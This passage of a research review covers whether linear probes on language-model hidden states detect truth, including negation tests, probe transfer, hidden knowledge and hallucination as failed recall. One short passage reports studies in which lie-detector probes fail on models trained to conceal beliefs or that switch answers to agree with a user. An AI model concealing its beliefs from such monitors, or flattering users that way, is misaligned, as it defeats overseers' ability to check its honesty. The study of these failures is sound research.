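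Their last experiment used the probe to choose among the model's sampled answers. The probe sometimes picked the right answer even when the model nearly always gave a wrong one. The gains were largest on questions where the model showed no preference for the right answer, partly because almost any other way of choosing will help on questions that a model mostly gets wrong. Overall accuracy is a fairer measure, and it did not always improve. The base version of Mistral-7B got 62% of trivia questions right when the probe chose, and 63% with greedy decoding.

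Pushing hidden states along a truth direction can also change a model's own answers. In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) used questions with answers labelled true or false to find attention heads, the parallel units within an attention layer, whose output was related to truth. When they shifted the output of those heads in the truthful direction as the model wrote, the model gave truthful answers more often. As with Ravulapalli and Chadha's pushes, this doesn't show that the model relies on the direction when nobody intervenes.

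### Predicting success before the first token

A probe on a finished answer might detect only the after-effects of a mistake. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, avoided this by recording hidden states after the question, before the model generated anything. They trained linear probes on these states to predict whether the models solved each mathematics or programming problem they attempted. This left the models' weights unchanged, unlike the experiments in which Kadavath and colleagues or Yax and colleagues trained a model to predict its own accuracy.

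They built two simple comparisons to find out whether the probes used more than the text of the problem. One predicted success from the number of words in the problem, and the other from the words themselves, with more weight given to rarer ones. The table shows some of the AUROCs for mathematics. For GPT-OSS-20B, an open OpenAI model with adjustable reasoning effort, success means that the most common of five answers was right.

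| Model | Problems solved | Linear probe | Words | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, greedy choice | 72.4% | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, greedy choice | 80.9% | 0.79 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, greedy choice | 52.5% | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.73 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, low effort | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, high effort | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.46 |

The probes usually beat both comparisons, although for Qwen2.5-1.5B, problem length was a better predictor than the linear probe. On programming tasks, the word-based comparison came much closer to the probes' performance.

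Prediction became harder as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned for longer. The drop in AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64 is less certain than it looks, because each figure averages three sets of problems and one set has only 30. At high effort the model got 28 of those 30 right, so a third of the high-effort average depends on two errors. But the same trend appeared on 2,975 competition problems, where the correlation between predicted and actual success rates fell from 0.58 at low effort to 0.50 at medium and 0.40 at high. The trend is plausible because, when the model reasons for longer, more of the outcome depends on tokens it hasn't yet produced. Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. A small neural network did reach an AUROC of 0.76 at high effort, but it was much worse than the linear probe on the competition problems.

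The competition problems also had difficulty ratings based on how students had performed. Probes predicted those ratings with correlations of 0.83 to 0.87 across the models, better than they predicted the models' own success. So the hidden states represent how hard a problem is for people more clearly than whether the model will solve it. But for GPT-OSS-20B, the probe trained on the model's own results predicted its failures better than the student ratings did, so that probe was measuring more than difficulty for people. A comparison with hidden states from a different model would have been a stricter test than word counts, because one model's hidden states on a trivia question can predict another model's success well.

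Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each problem to one of five combinations of model and reasoning effort. On one set of mathematics problems, this matched the accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B at high effort and cost about 70% less.

A probe that reads only the question can predict that a model is likely to get the capital of Australia wrong, but it can't distinguish a sampled "Canberra" from a sampled "Sydney", which a probe at the answer tokens can do. So on the questions tested, right and wrong answers can be partly separated using the model's hidden states, both before it answers and at the answer itself. This is enough to reject the last step of the one-process argument, that nothing inside the model bears on which answers are true. But the separation could still come largely from difficulty or familiarity, as Cheang and colleagues' results on associated hallucinations suggest.

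## Whether those classifiers read truth or something else

A probe that separates true statements from false ones detects some property on which they differ. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, argue that this property need not be truth. It could be "true and contains no negation", "true and easy to verify online" or "commonly believed", and a probe for any of these would have scored well on Azaria and Mitchell's statements. They compare the probe to an image classifier trained on cows only on grass and camels only on sand. The classifier may learn to recognise the ground and then label a cow on sand a camel.

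More varied training statements would help only up to a point. Researchers have to label the statements correctly, so they leave out disputed or ambiguous ones such as "France is hexagonal" and "We are morally responsible for our choices". The true statements that remain are mostly settled, widely believed and easy to look up, so these properties correlate with truth in almost any set researchers could use. If the labels contain a popular error, a probe for "commonly believed" may score higher than a probe for truth.

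### The negation tests

Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's probes on a LLaMA model with 33 billion parameters. They then negated some of the statements, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracies over three layers.

| Test statements | Scientific facts | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 81–83% | 72–77% |
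| Negated, with no negated statements in training | 37–41% | 43–56% |
| Negated, with some negated statements in training | 53–60% | 57–63% |

For the last row, the training data included the original statements about the test subject and negated statements about the other subject, but the probes still did only a little better than chance. The 37% is well below chance, as would be expected from a probe that relied on word association.

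Contrast-consistent search needs no labels, so it isn't restricted to settled facts. But when Levinstein and Herrmann applied it to statements paired with their negations, its accuracy was only 50 to 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score because the method keeps the better of two labelings. The loss was still very low. In two of the three layers, the probe had learned to detect negation, giving affirmative statements an average score of at least 0.97 and negated ones 0.04 or less, which satisfies both terms of the loss. Burns and colleagues had subtracted averages to prevent this, but the subtraction didn't work here.

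A better subtraction might fix that failure, but consistency alone can't isolate truth, because other properties also satisfy it. For example, the probability that a statement is true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also equals one.

### What would make an internal state a belief

Even an accurate probe might not read what the model itself relies on. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine a forecaster whose uncle is always wrong about the stock market. The forecaster makes accurate forecasts by reversing the uncle's predictions. These forecasts depend entirely on what the uncle says, but he doesn't believe them and still buys stocks based on his own wrong predictions.

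*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) proposes four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

- Accuracy: the readings are mostly right on matters that the model should have learned.
- Coherence: the readings fit together. If "Paris is in France" scores high, "Paris is not in France" should score low, and rewording a sentence should make no difference.
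- Uniformity: the same way of reading the state works for cities, numbers and people alike.
- Use: the model relies on the state when it works out what to output.

No single criterion is enough. Azaria and Mitchell's probes were accurate until they were tested on negated statements, and a probe that only detects the word "not" can meet a weak form of coherence. Use is hard to test because true beliefs would help an honest model and a deceptive one equally, but with opposite effects on the output. Marks and Tegmark changed a model's true-or-false judgments by altering its hidden states, which is evidence of use. But they also found different truth directions for statements about cities and for the negations of those statements, which Herrmann and Levinstein count as weak evidence against uniformity.

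A truth signal would not have to meet the last criterion, since a model can contain information it doesn't use. Uniformity matters more here, because a property that happens to match truth in one set of questions will often fail to match it in another.

### Moving a probe to new questions

In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes trained to detect correct answers on one task work on others, using models' own answers. Their main model, Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, answered seven sets of questions covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and mathematics. They used a language model to mark the answers, then trained a probe on each set to predict correctness from the hidden states at the end of the replies. Probes transferred among the general-knowledge sets, but their performance dropped substantially between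 most other pairs of sets.

They then compared the probes' directions by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Most pairs were below 0.5, but the probes for two of the general-knowledge sets were above 0.7. They also fitted probes that could use only a few of the 3,584 numbers in a hidden state. Most pairs of these probes shared fewer than 15% of the numbers they used. A probe trained on six sets didn't work well on the seventh. No weighted combination of the six directions matched the seventh set's own probe, even when they chose the weights using the seventh set.

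This makes a probe unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of question. With its ordinary threshold, a probe trained on the other sets accepted 34% of wrong answers on average, and in the worst fifth of tests it accepted 69% or more. A much stricter threshold reduced the average to 9%, but the probe then accepted only 24% of right answers.

Bao and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion. In Llama-3.1-8B, their probes trained on simple statements generally did better on the MMLU exam questions than probes trained on MMLU. On trivia questions, 55.3% of the model's sampled answers were right. The probe accepted 80.3% of the answers, and 64.1% of those were right. These figures imply that it accepted about 93% of the right answers but also about 65% of the wrong ones. The probe had evidently learned something that applies to new questions.

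Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, show how much such results depend on which layers researchers probe and how they probe them. In every layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from layer 4 onwards, probes trained on statements like "The city of Paris is in France" worked almost perfectly on similar statements. But in layers 4 to 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning that they almost always ranked false statements above true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked on both kinds of statement. Researchers who probed only layer 7 would therefore disagree with those who probed only layer 25 about whether the model has a general truth direction.

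Putting "Is the following correct?" before a simple fact also made the truth direction nearly perpendicular to the one found without the question. Including an instruction improved some transfers. Probes trained on sums with two operations reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on simple facts with an instruction, but transferred only weakly without one.

Probes had more trouble transferring to harder tasks. One such task used statements like "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund". A probe trained on the same task with only two cities had an AUROC of 0.57 on these statements, while a probe trained on the five-city statements reached 0.82. Some information about truth was therefore present, but the direction learned from the easier task captured little of it. The harder statements were also longer, and Poulis and colleagues can't rule out that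 length explains part of the effect.

These differences account for much of the disagreement between the studies. Azizian and colleagues labelled answers that the model had produced, while Poulis and colleagues labelled statements that the model only read, as Bao and colleagues did for training. The studies also set different standards for success. Suppose a probe has an AUROC of 0.70 on a new task where the task's own probe reaches 0.85. Bao and colleagues would count that as successful transfer because it is above 0.5, while Azizian and colleagues would treat the 0.15 gap as a failing. *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026), a study of medical questions, describes its findings as falling between these two positions. Its probes failed under negation and when the source of the questions changed, but a change between formal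 and informal language left them largely intact.

### General and specific truth directions

Both camps could be right if a model has many truth directions, some of which work for nearly every subject and others for only one. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) proposed this in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* and tested it mainly on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They trained probes on five types of truth: definitions, facts about the world, logic, fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and ethics. Probes trained on any one type worked well on the others.

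To separate general directions from specific ones, they trained a probe on all types together, deleted its direction from the hidden states, and trained another on what was left. The first five directions they found this way all worked across subjects. After deleting the shared directions, they trained probes on single subjects. These still did well on their own subject but were close to chance on the rest.

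They also argue that cosine similarity is a poor guide to whether two probes agree. Suppose a hidden state has two independent numbers, the first with a variance of 100 and the second with a variance of 1. One probe has weights of 1 and 3, and the other has weights of 1 and −3. Their cosine similarity is (1 − 9)/10 = −0.8, so they look almost opposite. But the second number hardly varies, so the probes give similar scores. Weighting each term by its variance gives

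(100 × 1 − 1 × 9) / (100 × 1 + 1 × 9) = 91/109 ≈ 0.83

This weighted version, called Mahalanobis cosine similarity, accounted for 98% of the variation in how well probes transferred, compared with 56% for the ordinary version. The 98% is less surprising than it looks because the weighted similarity is the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Each subject's own probe was nearly perfect, so any probe with similar scores had to do well. Still, the result means that right angles between directions are weak evidence that a model represents truth separately for each task, and the failed transfers are stronger evidence.

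It is less clear what the general directions are. A probe trained on all the subjects did well on all of them, which Ying and colleagues take as proof that a general direction exists. But Azizian and colleagues found that adding up separately trained probes worked about as well as training one probe on everything, because directions at right angles hardly interfere with each other. A direction that works on every subject in its training data could therefore be a sum of several unrelated ones. Ying and colleagues consider this possibility because their general direction was no use for steering. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on about a thousand factual questions, pushing along subject-specific directions raised the ratio of the right answer's probability to a wrong one's by about 5% on average, while pushing along the general direction lowered it by about 7%. There was hardly any effect where the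 model already preferred the wrong answer.

The probes trained on the five types also barely beat chance, with AUROCs of about 0.55, when a model abandoned its original answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on models role-playing characters such as conspiracy theorists, and many failed. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) trained 13 models to conceal beliefs that showed up in their written reasoning, and every detector based on hidden states or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models prompted to lie.

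These tests concern lies, not honest errors, but they show that a probe can follow what the context calls for instead of what is true. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) points out that a truth probe can also fail even when another linear probe could recover the truth from the same hidden states.

### A model that always answered yes

In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) ask whether a successful probe needed the hidden states. They gave models a set of premises and a possible conclusion, and asked them to answer YES or NO to whether the conclusion followed. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid. Each of the others differed from a valid one by a single change, such as a reversed negation or a swapped name.

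Qwen3-0.6B answered YES every time, so it was right exactly half the time, but its hidden states still contained information about which conclusions were valid. Probes on those states had an AUROC of 0.964 on argument structures that weren't in their training data, compared with 0.759 for a measure of how many words the conclusion shared with the premises.

With the premises removed, a probe still reached an AUROC of 0.817, because many of the altered conclusions sound implausible on their own. But for invalid conclusions that swapped who did what without changing the words, removing the premises lowered the AUROC from 0.915 to 0.592. The model had therefore checked conclusions against premises to some extent.

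The researchers then looked at the last step before the answer. The model's choice depends on a single number:

margin = score of YES − score of NO

When limited to these two answers, the model outputs YES if the margin is above 0. The margin was above 0 on every trial, but it was usually higher for valid conclusions. For example, the model would answer YES to both a valid conclusion with a margin of 3.5 and an invalid one with a margin of 2.4 (invented figures). Used to detect validity, the margin had an AUROC of 0.887 without a probe or any training. Moving the threshold from 0 to about 2.93 raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. The researchers chose the threshold on 29 argument structures and tested it on the thirtieth, repeating this for each structure. Setting the threshold at the median margin, which only requires knowing that half the conclusions are valid, worked just as well.

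Showing the model four worked examples had nearly the same effect. The average margin fell from 4.6 standard deviations above 0 to almost 0, and accuracy rose to 82%, while the order of the margins stayed largely the same. The examples seem to have moved the threshold more than they improved the model's logic. Across 90 combinations of model, wording and answer labels, accuracy was lower when the average margin was further from 0, with a rank correlation of −0.93. The base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had the bias towards YES, so preference training didn't cause it.

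From these comparisons, Villuri and colleagues distinguish three reasons why a model's answers might show no sign of the right verdict:

| Regime | AUROC of probe | AUROC of margin | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated | High | High | A different threshold |
| Concealed | High | Near 0.5 | Access to the hidden states |
| Absent | Low | Low | None, since no linear probe finds a verdict |

Qwen3-0.6B was mainly miscalibrated on the logic problems, and only the probe's lead of 0.076 over the margin reflects concealed information. That lead shrank to 0.010 in the 4-billion-parameter version and 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter version, which is small but probably real. On the 82 problems that the 4-billion version got wrong, a probe gave the right verdict 63% of the time.

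A second task tested whether the method could also show that a verdict was absent. The model had to judge a statement about where an ant ends up after moving around a grid. The false statements used positions that were correct for other paths, so the position alone did not indicate whether a statement was true. Qwen3-0.6B again always answered YES. After four to six moves, the margin had an AUROC of 0.54 and the probe 0.58, so the verdict was essentially absent. After two or three moves, the figures were 0.59 and 0.70, which suggests that the model had worked out part of the answer and that the margin did not reflect all of it.

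Some failures fall outside the three regimes. When the researchers asked for arbitrary letters instead of YES and NO, the 4-billion-parameter version's margin had an AUROC of 0.03 under one ordering of the options. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly but matched them to the wrong letters, which changing the threshold could not fix. The 8-billion-parameter version had a simpler problem, as 113 of its 1,200 free replies contained neither YES nor NO.

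These results come from small models and artificial problems whose premises are in the prompt, so they may not hold for facts recalled from memory. Still, the claim that a model "knows more than it shows" could often mean only that its output scores contain more information than the answer the software picks from them.

### Clues in the visible answer

Villuri and colleagues also had the models write the conclusions themselves, which is closer to how most studies of hallucination work. They compared hidden-state probes with a classifier that used only ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness. Two other language models marked the answers. For a model with 4 billion parameters, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.95 under strict marking and 0.97 under lenient marking, compared with 0.82 and 0.84 for the probes. The classifier did better because these models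 usually failed visibly, by writing fragments or half a conclusion. Four measures of the problem's difficulty also outperformed every probe of the hidden state before the answer.

When the researchers marked answers by matching keywords, the probes looked better and nearly matched the ten features (0.86 against 0.87). But keyword matching depends partly on how an answer looks, so a probe can predict the mark by detecting length or wording. This artefact persisted when they tested the probes on new argument structures.

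Villuri and colleagues point out that the hidden states may still contain more, but an experiment without such a comparison can't show whether they do. Studies of short factual answers are less exposed to this problem because "Sydney" and "Canberra" are both complete, well-formed answers, though they still differ in how often people write about them.

### Controls for a convincing study

A study that claims to have found a truth signal should therefore compare its probe with simpler classifiers trained and tested on the same examples.

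One baseline classifier should see only the prompt, including its length, subject and wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe as evidence of internal information only to the extent that it beats this kind of baseline. A classifier trained on a different model's hidden states would be a stricter baseline.

Another control classifier should be given only the text of the answer or statement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applied this control to Marks and Tegmark's probes. A classifier trained on the wording of their "larger than" and "smaller than" statements scored 0.49 on Spanish vocabulary, while the probes in LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B both scored 0.97, so wording can't explain the probes' transfer. But when the training data contained only "larger than" statements and the test only "smaller than" statements, the wording classifier scored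 0.00, the probe in LLaMA-2-13B scored 0.07, and the probe in LLaMA-2-70B scored 0.55. The LLaMA-2-13B probe had probably learned little more than whether the larger number came first.

A third baseline should use the model's output probabilities, with a threshold fitted on the same data as the probe. Without it, a researcher can't tell whether the probe detects information about truth that is missing from the output probabilities or information that is already there but poorly calibrated. Orgad and colleagues made a similar comparison and found that most of their probes' apparent ability to transfer disappeared.

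Finally, researchers should test the probe on new subjects without refitting it, and include cases where truth conflicts with the other property the probe is most likely to be detecting. *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (2026) did this with the model's own judgement of its answers as the other property. The researchers fitted directions for actual correctness and for the model's judgement on mathematics and film questions, then tested them on other questions where the two conflicted. The directions for correctness had AUROCs below 0.5 in all 16 comparisons, from 0.21 to 0.49, so they tended to match the model's mistaken judgement. The directions for the model's judgement had AUROCs above 0.5 in all 16. The same design would work for familiarity, using right answers about obscure people and wrong answers about famous ones.

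## Wrong answers from models that hold the right one

When a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia, it may never have learned that the capital is Canberra, or it may have learned this and failed to output it. If models often fail to output facts they have learned, many wrong answers draw on the same stored knowledge as right ones. Estimates of how often models fail this way vary widely, mainly because researchers use different tests of whether a model has learned a fact.

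### Ranking answers the model would not give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. They score the plausible answers to a question, pair each right answer with each wrong one, and compute K, the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher. K is an AUROC within a single question, except that ties count as failures.

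An external score uses only the model's output probabilities. They tried three: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and P(True), the probability the model assigns to the answer being correct. An internal score can also use hidden states, and theirs came from a linear probe applied after the model had read the question and the answer. If the internal score ranks answers better than any external one, they say the model has hidden knowledge.

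One of their questions asks which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma-2-9B usually answered "BMW".

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
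| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Ranking by generation probability puts "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but puts "Volvo Buses" above none of them, so K is 3/8. The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, so it picks out the best candidate. But it doesn't show that this candidate is right, because it scores even "Volvo Buses" below 0.5 and would reject every answer in the table at the usual threshold.

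Gekhman and colleagues tested instruct versions of Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors, sampling 1,000 answers to each. The probe's K was higher than the best external score's for every model and type of question. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

This is stronger evidence than most probing results because the probe has to choose between answers to the same question, so recognising a hard question or an obscure subject doesn't help it. The misplaced answer threshold that Villuri and colleagues found can't explain the gap either, since adding a constant to every score leaves the order unchanged. But a model might favour common strings such as "BMW" whatever the question. The definition of hidden knowledge requires the probe to beat every possible external score, and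 the researchers tried three. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) proposed adjusting an answer's probability for how likely it is in that kind of task whatever the question. An external score with that adjustment might narrow the gap.

On 56% of the questions, none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. The researchers then added the right answer to the candidates, and on 9% of all questions the probe ranked it above every wrong one. Orgad and colleagues had already found answers that a model encoded but rarely gave, whereas these never appeared in the samples. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe ranked highest raised accuracy only from 21.2%, the result with greedy decoding, to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the candidates had always included the right answer.

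### Errors on facts the model can state

A simpler test of whether a model has learned a fact is to ask for it several times. *HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) took one greedy answer and five sampled answers to each question. Llama-3.1-8B was right all six times on 66.0% of trivia questions and wrong all six times on 30.6%. *HACK* then repeated the questions that a model had always answered correctly, using different introductions, some of which imitated ordinary requests for help while others told the model to be accurate. Mistral-7B had correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean, but it answered the Pacific when told to give replies grounded in facts.

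Models got between 4% and 14% of these known facts wrong, depending on the model, the questions and the introduction. With ordinary requests, Llama-3.1-8B missed 5.2% of the trivia it knew, which is 3.4% of all the trivia questions. If it also still missed the 30.6% of questions it had never answered correctly, about one in ten of its errors was on a fact it could state. On a second set of questions, the same calculation gives about one in twenty.

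These shares are probably too low, because six wrong answers don't prove that a model lacks a fact, and in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment even 1,000 didn't. On the other hand, the researchers counted any answer that didn't exactly match the expected one as an error, though in a check of 40 supposed errors, only one was essentially right.

*HACK* also tested whether the two groups of errors differ internally. The researchers shifted the output of 48 attention heads away from its average for wrong answers and towards its average for right ones. This corrected 13 to 21% of the trivia errors on known facts, but only 5 to 7% of the errors on questions that the model had never answered correctly. The groups therefore differ in more than how the researchers labelled them, although the intervention left most errors in both uncorrected.

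Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) found in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* that models are often confident when they get a known fact wrong, so confidence often fails to reveal the error. They used the same six-answer test, then changed the prompt so that the question came from a child with a school project, or from students in a story with deliberate spelling mistakes. For each measure of confidence, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10 and 40% of the errors on known facts were above that threshold.

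About a fifth of these errors by the base version of Mistral-7B had a first-token probability of at least 0.5. In the instruct version, about a fifth had at least 0.9, which fits the loss of calibration that often follows further training. The instruct version's confident trivia errors also recurred across the two prompts more often than chance would predict. The two sets overlapped by 36%, compared with 8% for random sets of errors of the same size.

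Still, the test shows only that the model can give the right answer after a different prompt. The hidden states may not have contained that answer when the model made the mistake.

### Missing facts and failed recall in larger models

The models in those experiments had at most 27 billion parameters. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The title refers to two explanations for an error. The model may lack the fact (an empty shelf), or it may have the fact stored but be unable to retrieve it (a lost key).

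They count a fact as encoded if the model can usually supply it when given the original text up to that point. For example, a passage about the Scottish band Love and Money breaks off after "along with bassist", and the model should continue with Bobby Paterson. To count as knowing the fact, the model also has to answer four questions without the passage. Two ask for the bassist's name, and two ask which band Paterson helped to form.

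GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro encoded 95 to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall between a quarter and a third of them without step-by-step reasoning, and 11 to 12% with it. Failed recall accounted for more than 70% of GPT-5.2's failures. Small models more often lacked the facts. Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of them at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

Failed recall is thus far more prominent here than in *HACK*, partly because the models are larger and partly because the test for encoding a fact is easier than the test for knowing it. A fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds once with about a hundred words of helpful context, but it counts as known only if the model succeeds four times without that context. Some facts would meet only the first standard even if the model's memory worked well for most purposes.

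Comparisons between groups of facts are less affected by this. Gemini-3-Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from popular ones. Of the encoded facts, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. So when a model wrongly answers a question about an unfamiliar subject, the fact may well be in its weights. A detector of unfamiliar subjects could catch the error, but it would be detecting that the model has trouble recalling the fact, not that the fact is missing. Reverse questions show a similar pattern. Most models did worse on them than on direct questions when they had to produce the answer, but no worse when they could choose it from a list.

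Calderon and colleagues found no significant effect of phrasing on average, which is compatible with the errors that new prompts caused in the other two experiments. Rewording may make some right answers wrong and some wrong answers right, leaving the average unchanged. The other experiments started only with questions that the models had always answered correctly, so rewording could only introduce errors.

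Reasoning before answering helped models designed to reason recover 40 to 65% of the encoded facts that they couldn't recall directly, but only 5 to 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, also found that reasoning lets models answer simple factual questions that they could otherwise almost never answer. However, false statements in the reasoning make a false final answer more likely. According to *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026), models don't reason about remembered facts as well as they could by default, but reinforcement learning can improve this reasoning. When a model needs reasoning to reach the correct answer, the fact must usually have been in the weights already, but not necessarily in the hidden states before the reasoning began, because every added token changes the later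 hidden states.

### Probability divided among several wordings

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, looked for the right answer at the moment when the model makes its mistake. They used short factual questions, to which instruct models usually reply at once, and greedy choice. For each question they collected the accepted names of the right answer, took the first token of each, and added up the probabilities that the model gave to those tokens:

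P_mass = sum of P(token), over all tokens that begin a right answer

One of their examples has Saint Basil's Cathedral as the right answer, which has several accepted names:

| First token | Begins | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Saint | a right answer | 0.244 |
| C | a right answer | 0.131 |
| St | a right answer | 0.115 |
| Mos | a rival answer | 0.312 |

The right answer has more names than the wrong one, so its probability is split among three tokens. These add up to 0.490, and minor variants bring P_mass to 0.501. Greedy decoding still outputs "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", because it is the most probable single token, at 0.312.

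Holtzman and colleagues had called this division of probability surface form competition. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) shows that the division can't change the answer to a multiple-choice question if the strings outside the list of choices hold less probability than the top choice's lead over the next. The same reasoning applies to the cathedral, where "Mos" leads "Saint" by 0.068 and the other wordings of the right answer hold 0.257, enough to reverse the result.

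Yeom and colleagues call an error a commitment failure if P_mass is at least 0.2. They tested nine instruct models on 3,000 questions each. The table shows the smallest and largest model from each family.

| Instruct model | Errors | Commitment failures | First token belongs to a rival | First token fits, then the answer diverges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 2,751 | 453 (16%) | 81 | 372 |
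| Qwen2.5-72B | 1,908 | 777 (41%) | 114 | 663 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,559 | 401 (16%) | 84 | 317 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1,659 | 780 (47%) | 170 | 610 |

The share rose with model size in both families. From the smallest Llama model to the largest, the number of errors fell by about a third while the number of commitment failures almost doubled. Yeom and colleagues conclude that larger models know more but also "misfire more often on what they know".

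### Whether the probability belonged to the right answer

The last column of the table casts doubt on this conclusion. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model started with a token that fits the right answer and then continued with a different answer. In one of the researchers' examples, the model answers a question about Adam Smith with "Adam Levine". Suppose a model gives "Adam" a probability of 0.95, all of it as the start of "Adam Levine". P_mass would credit the full 0.95 to Adam Smith, although the model gave that answer no probability.

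Yeom and colleagues acknowledge this ambiguity in answers that diverge after the first token, but they treat the remaining cases, in which the first token belongs to a rival, as free of it. Their own example suggests that these cases can be ambiguous too, because "Saint" and "St" also begin the names of many other cathedrals, and "C" could begin almost anything. They also list "The" as a common first token for the two smallest Qwen models, and that token would be credited to any right answer with an accepted name like "The Beatles".

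They do prove a limit on the possible error, where belief means the probability that the model gives to the right answer itself:

|P_mass − belief| ≤ (1 − γ) + (K − 1)ε

Here γ is the chance that the model would begin the right answer with one of the listed tokens, K is the number of possible answers, and ε is the highest chance that it would begin any one rival answer with a listed token. With 101 possible answers and an ε of 0.01, the limit is 1, so it rules out nothing. When a rival shares a first name with the right answer, ε is much larger than 0.01.

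The share falls from 16–47% of errors to 3–10% if we count only the errors that began with a rival's token. This estimate is safer, but it leaves out any diverging answers in which the model did have the right answer available.

The grading may also have inflated the figures. A reply counted as wrong if it failed a text match against the accepted names. In the two largest instruct models, 77 to 83% of the diverging answers began with at least the first two tokens of an accepted name. Some of these may be right answers in a form that wasn't on the list, such as "Saint Basil's" without "Cathedral". The models were almost certain of the second token in these cases, which fits both a confident right answer and a confident mistake. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* excluded between 10 and 45% of apparent errors because they might have been synonyms, variant wordings or formatting problems.

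The choice of 0.2 as the threshold matters less, because larger models have higher shares at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4. Raising the threshold across that range lowers the share from 54% to 37% for Llama-3.1-70B and from 28% to 6.5% for Qwen3.5-0.8B. The evidence from longer answers is harder to use because the reported values conflict. For full-sentence replies from Qwen3.5-9B, the main results give an average P_mass of 0.77 for wrong answers, but an appendix describes it as near zero throughout.

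### Divided probability or a stronger rival

Yeom and colleagues also compared errors that began with a rival answer's token to correct replies that met the same 0.2 threshold. In Qwen3.5-9B, the right answer's most probable token averaged 0.26 in the errors and 0.78 in the correct replies. Their appendix puts the total probability of the right answer's tokens at about 0.26 in the errors and 0.79 in the correct replies, so the two groups differ mainly in that total. Yeom and colleagues instead describe the errors as having the same total spread more thinly, as with the cathedral.

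In the largest instruct models, one token typically had at least 99% of the right answer's probability, so almost none was split among other wordings. The rival answer's token usually had more probability than all the wordings of the right answer combined, about 1.45 times as much in Llama-3.1-70B and 1.65 times as much in Qwen2.5-72B. Adding up the probabilities of each answer's wordings before choosing corrected only about 2% of these errors in the two largest instruct models, and about 6% in their base versions.

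Cases like the cathedral example do occur, but they are uncommon. The typical case is closer to the invented example in which the model gives Sydney a probability of 0.55 and Canberra 0.35. The right answer has substantial probability, but less than the wrong one.

Further training seems to make such preferences stronger. In errors that began with a rival's token, the average probability of that token rose with model size from 0.31 to 0.57 in the Qwen instruct models and from 0.33 to 0.49 in the Llama ones. In the base models it stayed near 0.3. It is less clear that further training makes commitment failures more common. At the 0.2 threshold, they made up 41% of errors in Qwen2.5-72B's instruct version and 42% in its base.

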